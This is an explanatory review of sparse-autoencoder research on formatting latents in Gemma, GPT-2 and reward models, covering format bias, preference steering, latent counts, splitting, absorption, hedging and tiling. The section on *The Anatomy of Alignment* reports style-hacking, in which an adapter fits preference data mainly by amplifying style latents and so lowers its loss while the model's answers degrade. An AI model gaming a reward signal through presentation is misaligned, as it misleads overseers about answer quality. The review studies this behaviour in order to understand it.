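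Matched pairs could also isolate more than markup. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related method for length, sycophancy and confidence, in which an encoder similar to an SAE learns from differences between preferred and rejected answers. For length, it uses both rewrites that lengthen an answer and rewrites that shorten it. The formatting equivalent would be to add markup to answers originally written as plain prose. These answers would have paragraphs where GPT-4.1 mini's have lists, so comparing them with properly laid-out versions could also reveal position features.

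### The same latents in other reward models

If the latents come from the base model, the ten selected for one reward model might work in another. Sun, Yu and colleagues took the ten latents they had found with the Skywork model and zeroed them in the other five.

| Reward model | Hard, unchanged | Hard, own latents | Hard, Skywork's latents | Average, unchanged | Average, own latents | Average, Skywork's latents |
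|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 47.5 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| URM | 53.7 | 61.0 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 51.0 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 43.8 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Tulu 3 | 33.9 | 44.2 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |

Accuracy on Hard rose in all five models, which the researchers describe as strong transfer, but average accuracy fell in four. The exception, URM, is a further-trained version of the same Skywork model, so its result is weak evidence about unrelated reward models. QRM also builds on a Skywork model, but a later version.

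Tulu's reward model changed most. Its accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, so it now did better when the wrong answer had the better formatting. Its accuracy on Normal fell by more than ten points, which removing a bonus for formatting can't explain. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest that Tulu's model also uses these latents to score answers on clarity and structure, which is plausible because a reward model could reasonably favour well-organised answers. Alternatively, the dictionaries may reconstruct Tulu's activations badly in the layers where Skywork's latents are.

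In the Skywork model itself, zeroing the ten latents lowered the Easy score by 5 points, compared with nearly 38 in Tulu's model. Reward models with the same base can therefore share detectors for markup but differ greatly in how much they rely on them. Anyone applying the method to a new reward model would have to test it there first.

### Steering latents to fit preferences

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used preference training to select which latents to change, then looked at how many of the useful changes involved formatting.

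They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of each. The model and the dictionary stayed fixed. The only part they trained was an adapter, a one-layer network that takes in the residual stream x at each token and produces a change v for every latent. If f contains the latents' original activations, the new residual stream is

```
f′ = ReLU(f + v)
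x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)
```

A positive entry in v strengthens a latent, and a negative entry weakens it, but never below zero. Only the difference between f′ and f goes back into the model, so imperfect reconstruction can't affect the output as it can in *SteerRM*. A threshold and a penalty keep most entries of v at zero. On average, the adapter changed 95 latents per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

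Ferrao and colleagues took their training data from UltraFeedback, a set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. In the version they used, the preferences come from a reward model's ratings. If that reward model had a format bias, the preferences would contain it too.

The adapter minimised the loss from a method called SimPO:

```
L = −ln s( β [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)] − γ )
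```

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer, s is the logistic function, β is 10 and γ is 5. If ℓ is the same for both answers, the loss is about 5.0. The loss falls towards zero as ℓ for the preferred answer increases relative to ℓ for the rejected one.

A language model had identified two groups of latents from their labels. The alignment group covers subjects such as honesty, ethics and safety. The style group covers lists, markdown and punctuation, as well as brevity and markers of tone. After training, the researchers disabled the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss again. They also trained new adapters that couldn't change the style latents.

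| Condition | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment latents disabled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style latents disabled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both disabled | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter without style latents | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the 2B model, disabling the style changes undid 58% of the adapter's improvement, while disabling the alignment changes undid 1%. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Per latent, the style group's effect was about 37 times as large as the alignment group's in the 2B model and 5.5 times as large in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter lowers the loss mainly by using presentation as a stand-in for quality, which they call style-hacking.

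The figures support this better for the small model than for the large one. In the 9B adapter, style mattered more than honesty and safety, but more than half of the improvement must have come from latents in neither group, because the adapter kept 55% of it with both groups disabled.

The per-latent comparison also ignores how active the latents are. In the 2B model, the style latents accounted for 46 to 53% of all latent activation on three benchmarks, compared with 16 to 21% in the 9B model. An adapter can have a large effect through a group that contains half of the activation, whatever the group represents. This could explain much of the difference between the two models.

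The new 9B adapter, trained without style latents, reached a loss of 2.62 and achieved 96% of the original improvement. The original adapter relied on style latents, but retraining found almost equally good changes using other latents. Some of these changes may still have involved formatting, because the labels missed many of the style latents in the 9B dictionary. In the 2B model, the new adapter achieved only 70% of the original improvement, so the style latents were harder to replace.

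### Lower loss and worse answers

The full adapters made both models almost unusable. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge whether a model's answers beat a reference model's, the win rate fell from 8.48% to 0.98% for the 2B model and from 34.71% to 0.20% for the 9B model. The 9B model solved 75.7% of the GSM8K mathematics problems before training and none with the adapter.

When asked about actors who started on Broadway, the steered model kept the most visible formatting, such as headings and lists, but lost the spaces between words in its introduction. The answer began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers", and the introduction was followed by a clutter of bold markers, bullets, underscores and invented titles.

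The loss can be low even when the model writes such answers, because SimPO compares the probabilities of two existing answers and does not evaluate the text the model generates. Suppose the model at first gives both answers an average log-probability of −1 per token, and the adapter lowers the preferred answer to −3 and the rejected one to −3.8. The loss falls from 5.0 to 0.05, but the typical probability of a token in the preferred answer falls from 37% to 5%, so the model has become much less likely to write anything like it.

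Many other training methods penalize moving too far from the original model, but SimPO does not. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without this penalty, the adapter pushed style latents to extreme values and overwrote the content. Results from their retrained adapters only partly support this. When the adapters couldn't change the latents labelled as style, the win rate was 2.93% for the 2B model and 5.57% for the 9B model. This recovered about a quarter and a sixth, respectively, of what the original adapters had lost, so most of the damage remained.

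The most strongly amplified latents are also hard to interpret as style. In the 2B model, they include latents labelled as formatting in code or markup (56395), dashes (3876) and paragraph beginnings (15418). But for the questions about Broadway, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s, the largest change was to a latent labelled as relating to legal terms (10827), though none of the answers reads like a legal document. The researchers describe these changes as a formatting mask that the adapter applies regardless of the question, but the labels alone don't establish that.

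All this limits what we can infer from the adapter about ordinary preference training, which changes weights throughout the model. Ferrao and colleagues also tested a 9B model that the SimPO team had trained in the ordinary way. Its loss was 2.74, close to the adapter's 2.46, yet it solved 77.8% of the GSM8K problems. Ordinary training reached a similar loss without the same damage, so it must have changed the model differently in at least some respects. At 2B, however, ordinary training also reduced the GSM8K score, from 53.5% to 4.4%.

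The experiment shows that the preferences in this dataset contain something a model can fit by changing style latents. This matches the biases that *From Lists to Emojis* found in judges. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinarily trained model also fits the preferences this way. To test that, researchers could run the original and trained models on the same answers, measure how the style latents differ, and cancel those differences in the trained model. If the loss rose as sharply as it did with the 2B adapter, ordinary training would rely on style too. One obstacle is that a dictionary made for the original model may not fit the trained one.

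### Conversational latents in a related study

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, also steered SAE latents towards the preferences in UltraFeedback, but without training an adapter. They calculated how much more often each latent is active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and did this separately for different kinds of prompt:

```
A_ij = (1/N) Σ_k g_i(x_k) [ρ_j(preferred_k) − ρ_j(rejected_k)]
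```

Here N is the number of prompts, g_i(x_k) is 1 if latent i is unusually active in prompt k and 0 otherwise, and ρ_j is latent j's activation density within an answer. For a new prompt, the method adds up the rows of A for the latents most active in that prompt. Then, while the model writes, the method weakens the 16 latents with the lowest totals, but only at tokens where they are already active.

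This gentler method didn't ruin the text. Gemma 2 9B's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o marked out of ten, rose from 4.39 to 5.02, while its AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 21.1 to 20.0. Language models judged both tests and may favour certain styles, as Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge.

They then examined the 50 latents in layer 39 of Gemma 2 9B most associated with preferred answers and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. GPT-5 mini described and categorized each of these latents, along with 50 random ones.

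| Category | Associated with rejected answers | Associated with preferred answers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure (including list markers and formatting) | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Like Ferrao and colleagues, Wedgwood and colleagues found that preferences had more to do with how an answer is written than with its subject. But they note that their results on formatting differ. Structure latents were no more common among the selected latents than in the random sample, and most of the selected latents had descriptions such as polite opening phrases or filler.

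Part of the disagreement may come from how the categories are defined. The style group in *The Anatomy of Alignment* includes punctuation and tone, some of which would count as discourse or grammar here. The models and dictionaries also differ. Wedgwood and colleagues first trained both on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant, which may have made conversational latents more prominent. They also looked at a late layer, while the adapters worked at layer 12.

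Their ranking also favours latents that are active on many tokens. Suppose a bold-marker latent is active on 2% of the tokens in preferred answers and never in rejected ones, while a latent for common connecting words is active on 30% of the tokens in preferred answers and 25% in rejected ones. The bold latent separates the answers perfectly, but its difference is only 2 percentage points, compared with 5 for the other. Ranking the latents by how well they distinguish preferred from rejected answers would reduce this bias against rare markers.

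As in Xie's steering tests, a latent's description can leave out its effect on formatting. In a separate test, Wedgwood and colleagues switched off individual latents and measured how the answers changed in conciseness, friendliness, structure and other qualities. Among the five latents with the largest overall effects, switching off number 3491 changed structure most, making the answers more structured. GPT-5 mini had described this latent as responding to everyday words on many unrelated topics.

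## How much of a dictionary is given to formatting

Ferrao and colleagues had to sort all the latents in two dictionaries by type to see which types their adapters relied on. The resulting count of formatting latents is the most direct available, although the raw totals are too low.

### The raw count

The researchers had the language model DeepSeek V3 classify each latent as either "formatting-related" or "not-formatting-related" from its Neuronpedia label alone, without the texts that activate the latent. This sorting and a second one, for alignment, cost about 20 dollars together, so it would be cheap to repeat on other dictionaries.

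| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 of 26 | 12 of 42 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Average number active per token | 73 | 130 |
| Classified as formatting | 15,391 | 1,889 |
| Share of the dictionary | 23.5% | 11.5% |

The formatting category is broad. The instructions to DeepSeek V3 list bullets, headings, code formatting and whitespace, but also punctuation, capital letters (including those of proper nouns), repeated text, answer length, special characters and formal or informal tone. They don't mention citations or tables. The total could therefore include latents for commas or capitalised surnames. Latents for lists, markdown, code layout and citations make up only part of it, and Ferrao and colleagues don't break it down.

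### Correcting for missed labels

One of the researchers also judged 300 random labels from each dictionary, without knowing the classifier's answers.

| Who called the label formatting | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 69 | 23 |
| Only the person | 25 | 44 |
| Only the classifier | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 201 | 228 |

The classifier rarely marked a label as formatting when the person didn't, but it missed many that the person marked. It found 69 of the person's 94 formatting labels for the 2B model and only 23 of 67 for the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues tested whether the classifier's false positives could undermine their conclusions about the adapter. The missed labels matter more for counting formatting features, because they outnumber the false positives by five to one in the 2B sample and almost nine to one in the 9B sample.

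The simplest correction is to use the person's own rate, which is 94 of 300 (31.3%) for the 2B model and 67 of 300 (22.3%) for the 9B model. For a share s in a random sample of n labels, the 95% margin of error is roughly

```
1.96 × √( s (1 − s) / n )
```

This gives about 5 percentage points either way for both models.

A more precise estimate also uses the classifier's answers for the whole dictionary. It takes the labels that the classifier called formatting and keeps the fraction that the person agreed with. Then it takes the remaining labels and adds the fraction that the person called formatting:

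```
2B:  0.235 × 69/74  +  0.765 × 25/226  =  0.304
9B:  0.115 × 23/28  +  0.885 × 44/272  =  0.238
```

The table compares the three estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole dictionary | 23.5% | 11.5% | 12.0 |
| Person, 300 labels | 31.3% (26–37) | 22.3% (18–27) | 9.0 (2–16) |
| Both combined | 30.4% (27–34) | 23.8% (20–28) | 6.6 (1–12) |

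The combined estimates correspond to about 19,900 formatting latents in the 2B dictionary and 3,900 in the 9B one. According to the classifier, formatting took up twice as large a share of the 2B dictionary as of the 9B one, a gap of 12 points. After the correction, the share is only about 1.3 times as large and the gap is 6.6 points, so missed labels account for nearly half of the apparent gap. The true gap could be as small as one point.

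The remaining gap does not show that larger models have proportionally fewer formatting latents, because the two dictionaries differ in other ways. The 9B dictionary is a quarter as wide as the 2B dictionary and has almost twice as many latents active per token. Layer 12 is also nearly halfway through the 2B model but less than a third of the way through the 9B model.

The intervals cover only the sampling error from drawing 300 labels. A second annotator might classify some labels differently, for example by not counting capitalised names as formatting, which could move both estimates by several points. The person and the classifier also relied on the same labels, so neither could recognise a formatting latent whose label describes only a topic, as with the bold-marker latent from the reward models.

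The labels that the person marked could also give a rough count of the narrower category. If 20 of the 94 marked for the 2B model were about lists, markdown, code layout or citations, such latents would make up about 7% of the dictionary, give or take 3 points.

### Latents, active latents and activation

Weighting latents by how often they are active can greatly change a category's share. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress words beginning with a particular letter, 20% of the dense latents in that layer. That implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384. But each is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, so together they account for more than ten active latents per token on average.

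Ferrao and colleagues measured two other shares, both in the unmodified models and both using the classifier's uncorrected list.

| Formatting's share of | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| all latents | 23.5% | 11.5% |
| the latents active at a token | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| summed activation | 46–53% | 16–21% |

The second row comes from the preference data and the third from three benchmarks. Multiplying the second row by the average number of active latents gives about 14 formatting latents per token in the 2B model and 15 in the 9B model. These counts are almost the same, so the percentages differ mainly because the 9B dictionary has more latents active at once.

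By this measure, formatting is the smaller of the two groups the researchers studied. Alignment latents made up 22.8% of the active latents in the 2B model and 19.2% in the 9B model. The comparison is rough, since the person agreed with only about half of the classifier's alignment labels.

In the 2B model, formatting accounts for a fifth of the active latents but about half of the summed activation, so active formatting latents must be about four times as strong on average as other active latents. In the 9B model, they are less than twice as strong. These ratios are approximate because the two measurements used different texts.

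A few very strong latents could produce most of this difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how evenly activation is spread across latents in hundreds of SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and 3.3% of the latents supplied half of all activation. In one extreme case, a single latent supplied 60%. If activation is concentrated like this in the 2B dictionary, classifying a few strong latents differently could change the formatting share by many percentage points.

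The share of summed activation depends most on strong latents, whose labels are also less reliable. Zhang and Wang scored each label by how well it predicted a latent's activation on new text, and the labels of the latents that contributed most to summed activation tended to score worse. One label in this group, about XML tags and attributes such as `minOccurs`, scored zero, while another, about commas between list items, scored the maximum of 1.

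Ferrao and colleagues describe summed activation as a share of the residual stream's energy, but it isn't quite a share of what the dictionary reconstructs. Suppose two latents have activations of 3 and 1, with decoder directions of length one that are perpendicular. The stronger latent supplies 75% of the summed activation but 90% of the squared length of the reconstructed vector. If the directions were opposite, the two contributions would partly cancel. A more direct measure would be to zero the whole formatting group and see how much the reconstruction error grows:

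```
increase in error = ‖x − x̂ without formatting latents‖² − ‖x − x̂‖²
```

The same increase for random groups with equally many active latents would provide a baseline.

### Counts from other dictionaries

The closest match to the count in Gemma comes from a random sample of 50 latents from layer 39, which Wedgwood and colleagues used as a control in their preference study. Six of the 50 fell into the structure category, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24%. This category was narrower than the one for layer 12, so one would expect a lower figure even if the two layers had the same number of formatting latents.

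The most detailed layer-by-layer count is in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a study of how language models relate to brain activity. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 sorted the latents into five categories using the 20 tokens that activated each one most strongly, and two graduate students checked 500 latents per layer. The share of "lexical" latents, which respond to a word's surface form, fell from 55% in layer 0 to 25% in layer 12, 11% in layer 24 and 5% in layer 44.

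Guo and colleagues' example of this category responds to noun endings such as "-ment" and "-ness", so the category isn't formatting. A newline latent would probably count as lexical, but a latent for the third item of a list might count as syntactic or uninterpretable.

Still, the trend is a reason to be careful when comparing layers. The depths of the two Gemma dictionaries correspond roughly to layers 22 and 14 of GPT-2 XL, where the lexical share is about 12% and 21%. If formatting latents followed the same trend, the 9B dictionary would have a larger share than the other, but it has a smaller one. Either the trend doesn't carry over to formatting in Gemma, or the differences in model, width and sparsity outweigh it.

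Zhang and Wang compared labels across many types of SAE, using keywords to sort the labels into XML, punctuation, structure, grammar and function words. The keywords for structure included "beginning" and "end", which also occur in labels unrelated to layout. The keywords for function words included "the" and "of", which a program matching literally would find in almost any English label. This may be why so many labels of the strongest latents fell into several categories at once. Shares based on these keywords would not be comparable with the count in Gemma.

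A count for a dictionary trained on different text would also be useful. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary that Goodfire trained on chat conversations, for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The paper uses the dictionary's labels to compare and cluster documents, but doesn't measure how much of the dictionary each kind of latent takes up. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents have labels. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire removed many latents for harmful content. If so, the share of formatting among the labelled latents would be slightly higher than in the full dictionary, since the missing latents would mostly be about topics.

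| Study | Dictionary | What it counted | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues, corrected | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | formatting, including punctuation, capitals and tone | 30% |
| Ferrao and colleagues, corrected | Gemma 2 9B, layer 12 | the same | 24% |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 39 | structure, including list markers | 12% (6 of 50) |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, layers 0 to 44 | surface form, including word endings | 55% falling to 5% |
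| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 25 | dense latents of any kind | about 0.6% |

None of these studies applied one definition of formatting to several layers, widths, training corpora or types of SAE, so the differences between the rows can't show how any of these factors affects the share of the dictionary given to formatting.

### What "crowding" could mean

The evidence suggests that formatting takes up a lot of space in two dictionaries, but only if the category includes punctuation, capitals and tone. For lists, markdown, code and citations alone, nobody yet knows whether the share is closer to 3% or 20%.

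A dictionary can also contain fewer distinct features than latents. In standard ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents with nearly the same decoder direction. Among the quarter of latents that contributed most to activation, they found about 3 such pairs per latent in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 latents and 21 in one of roughly 65,000. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are of a different type, so these numbers may not apply to them. But if the 15,391 formatting latents include many near-copies, the model represents fewer than 15,391 kinds of formatting.

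Crowding could also mean that latents compete to be active at a single token. This can happen in a TopK dictionary, where a comma latent might displace a latent for the topic of the sentence. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, which doesn't limit the number of active latents, so the 14 or 15 formatting latents active at a typical token don't directly keep any other latent from activating.

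In the strongest sense, formatting displaces other subjects, meaning the dictionary would have learned more latents for them if it had needed fewer for formatting. Counting the latents in an existing dictionary can't establish this, because the count doesn't show what the dictionary would otherwise contain. A method used by Sun and colleagues could test it. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. The same could be done with the directions of formatting latents, keeping the width and sparsity fixed and removing equally many random directions as a control. If formatting displaces other subjects, the new dictionary should contain latents for subjects that were missing from the original. If it contains only finer divisions of subjects that were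 already there, formatting took up space in the original dictionary without excluding any subjects.

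## Why formatting takes so many latents

After correction for missed labels, formatting in the broad sense takes up about 30% of one Gemma dictionary and 24% of another. The model may represent that many separate formatting features. SAE training may also favour common surface patterns and give several latents to what the model represents as one feature. Both explanations could be true, and the balance between them seems to vary with the kind of formatting latent.

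### Why common features come first

Training reduces an SAE's average loss over all tokens. A latent that helps a little on very many tokens can therefore be worth more than one that helps a lot on very few:

```
value per token ≈ share of tokens on which the latent is active × error it removes there
```

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Latent | Active on | Error removed when active | Value per token |
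|---|---|---|---|
| any newline | 1 token in 50 | 4 | 0.08 |
| one of eight kinds of newline | 1 token in 400 | 1 more | 0.0025 |
| beekeeping | 1 token in 20,000 | 40 | 0.002 |

The eight kinds might include newlines after a full stop, after a colon, between list items and in code. Each kind makes up 1 token in 400, so together they cover all the newlines, which are 1 token in 50. When the beekeeping latent is active, it removes forty times as much error as one of the eight, but it is active so rarely that it removes less error on average across all tokens. In a dictionary with room for only nine latents, all nine would therefore go to newlines. Beekeeping would have to come up on more than 1 token in 16,000 to displace one of them.

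Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formal version of this argument. They treat training as the problem of dividing N latents among the model's features:

```
expected loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ),   where Σᵢ nᵢ = N
```

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it is present. In the simplest case, a feature is either on or off. Its loss is 1 without a latent and λ (the sparsity penalty) with one, and more latents don't reduce it further. The first latent reduces the overall loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common features. This fits the finding by Templeton and colleagues that a concept's frequency largely predicts whether a dictionary includes it.

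The loss measures only how closely the SAE reconstructs the activations, not how much each feature matters for the model's predictions. Formatting could therefore take up a larger share of a dictionary than its importance justifies.

Frequency alone doesn't explain a 30% share. In the simple version of the model, the newline feature gets one latent, however common it is. The eight variants get latents only if each is a separate feature, or if dividing one feature among several latents lowers the loss. The number of common markers is also limited, and a dictionary of 65,536 latents has room for all of them and for many topics.

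### Code and web markup in the training text

If frequency matters, the number of formatting latents depends partly on the text used to train the dictionary. Suppose an indentation latent is active only in code, on a tenth of the tokens, and removes 1 unit of error each time. In text that is 2% code, it removes an average of 0.002 units per token, the same as the beekeeping latent, but in text that is 20% code, it removes 0.02.

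Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 250 million tokens of the Pile, which includes a lot of code and web text. They then added one latent and trained for another 250 million tokens. The new latent became active on links to stylesheets in HTML, such as the file name `bootstrap.min.css`. This is a single latent from a single run, and another starting point might have led to a different feature, but a corpus without HTML could hardly have produced this feature.

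Dictionaries trained on one kind of text would test the frequency argument better. If it is right, a dictionary trained on Python should divide indentation more finely than one trained on general text, and have few latents for citations or markdown lists. Suitable dictionaries exist, including the SIEVE project's for Python code and Goodfire's for chat, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of surface and topical latents in either. A fair comparison would keep the model, layer, width and sparsity the same and change only the training text. If the total share of formatting latents hardly changed, frequency could not be the main reason for it.

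### Splitting and combining

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation to explain feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger one may replace it with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The general punctuation direction then remains only as part of each narrower latent's decoder direction. Similarly, one latent for list markers could split into separate latents for dashes, asterisks and numerals.

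Splitting takes up much of the extra room in a larger dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and others that compared a dictionary with one twice its size. Only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts from the smaller dictionary more sparsely.

Topical latents also split, but formatting latents may split further because formatting combines with almost any subject. Bussmann and colleagues describe how an SAE can learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", because then only one latent has to be active rather than two. Suppose a model represents 6 kinds of markup and 30 genres. Representing them separately would take 36 latents, with two active at a time, while representing each combination, such as bulleted recipes, would take 180, with one active at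 a time.

Many such combinations are common enough to be worth a latent. If list dashes make up 1 token in 100, and 2% of them are in recipes, then dashes in recipes make up 1 token in 5,000. That is four times as common as beekeeping in the earlier example. A combination of two rare topics would be far too rare to be worth a latent.

A count based on labels would include many of these combined latents as formatting and so overstate the number of formatting features in the model, perhaps by a large factor. A two-by-two test of marker and genre on a random sample of formatting latents would show how many respond to a marker in only one genre.

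### How absorption favours narrow latents

In absorption, as with the linked list items, a general latent fails to activate in some of the cases it appears to cover, and narrower latents activate instead. For example, a newline latent might be inactive after a colon because a latent for "newline that opens a list" covers those cases.

Absorption makes narrow formatting latents more valuable than we would expect from frequency alone. A latent for newlines that open lists reduces error, and it also keeps the general newline latent inactive at those tokens, which avoids that latent's penalty. In a dictionary that allows a fixed number of active latents, this frees a place for another latent.

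This explanation depends on features often occurring together. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tested it by breaking up the usual combinations. During SAE training, they replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "...". They then scored the dictionaries, which all had 4,096 latents, from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less absorption.

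| Average active latents | Pythia-160M, normal text | Pythia-160M, masked text | Gemma 2 2B, normal text | Gemma 2 2B, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking reduced absorption in six of the eight comparisons and slightly increased it in the other two, both for Gemma with many active latents. Absorption was also lower with more active latents, as expected if sparsity pressure causes it. The improvements are small, however, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues didn't examine formatting latents. Their method could even add formatting latents, because "..." takes up nearly a third of the tokens in the masked text, and by the frequency argument latents for that string would be very valuable.

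### How hedging mixes formatting into other latents

Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging, which is Chanin and colleagues' term for what happens when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features. The latent that represents the first feature also takes on some of the second, because this lowers the average reconstruction error.

Suppose that list dashes have direction p, links have direction c, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length one. A dash is present alone on 20% of tokens and together with a link on 5%. If there is only one latent, pointing in the direction p cos θ + c sin θ, the average squared length that it recovers is

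```
0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²
```

This is largest where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.5, so θ is about 13 degrees. The best "dash" latent has a link component 0.24 times as large as its dash component. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on artificial data with the same probabilities and found a ratio of about a quarter. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help, since the link component doesn't make the latent active any more often. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for the first has a negative component of the second.

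The stylesheet latent is an example from a real model. Adding it made some of the existing latents lose part of its direction, whereas without hedging they should have stayed unchanged. The largest loss was in latent 3094, which responds to the HTML attribute `rel`, used mainly in links to stylesheets. Before the new latent was added, latent 3094 had partly represented stylesheets as well.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much stronger at 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at the largest width, so most dictionaries in this literature probably have some.

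Hedging makes formatting latents harder to count, though it doesn't create more of them. A latent labeled only as "recipes" may contain some of the direction for bullets. It would then activate slightly more on any bulleted text, and amplifying it could make a model write more bullets. Hedging might contribute to the lower share of formatting latents in the narrower Gemma 2 9B dictionary, but nobody has measured it there.

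### Tiling continuous quantities

A character count or a position in a sentence takes a range of values rather than being simply present or absent, so several latents can each cover part of the range. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents do this for the character count. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling and ask whether it could leave fewer latents for rarer features.

They trained small SAEs to rebuild points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens. To see what this would do in a large dictionary, they assumed that the loss on a feature with n latents is n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). At the best division, moving one latent from one feature to another gains nothing. This gives

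```
nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))
features with at least one latent ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))   if β < α
```

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the second exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature could use extra latents in this way, a dictionary of 100 million latents still found only 3 million features.

Formatting would be a natural candidate for this, because layout positions are relevant at almost every token. But the effect depends on all the points on the circle being the same distance from the centre, which may not be true in language models. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension.

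The character count is consistent with this lower number. Its curve in Haiku needs about six dimensions, which suggests about 12 latents. Gurnee and colleagues found ten, and they found similar latents in crosscoders of different sizes, whereas unlimited tiling would produce more in the larger ones. The match isn't exact, because Haiku's latents cover successive ranges of the count, while Michaud and colleagues think theirs pointed in both directions along each dimension.

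At that rate, tiling would use few latents. Fifty layout quantities with 12 latents each would need 600 latents, less than 1% of a dictionary of 65,536.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded latents in real dictionaries. Latents that tile a curve finely should have almost the same decoder direction as their neighbours, but few latents did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they checked, these neighbours were all dead, meaning they never activated across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. Near-copies therefore probably don't account for many of the formatting latents in the same layer.

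The researchers leave open whether tiling is a serious problem, because they don't know the true values of α and β. They estimated α from how quickly activation frequency falls between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The exponents were −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the exponent should be −(1+α), which would make α negative. Tiling would then not take over, whatever β is. In any case, splitting and absorption change how often latents are active, so these frequencies are a poor guide to the frequencies of the model's features.

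### What retraining shows about dense latents

For dense latents, there is direct evidence that the cause lies in the model's activations. In the retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues, few dense latents formed once their directions were removed. As a control, removing the directions of equally many other latents didn't have this effect, at a width of either 16,384 or 32,768.

Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents represent signals in the model's residual stream that are active on many tokens. If the latents were a by-product of SAE training, new ones should have formed from what was left after the originals were removed, but they didn't. Training for longer didn't reduce their number either.

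The result may not apply to formatting. Layer 25 is near the end of the model, far from most of the latents that track sentences and paragraphs. Repeating the experiment in layer 5 would be a better test for those latents. Most formatting latents aren't dense, and their number could still depend heavily on the training method.

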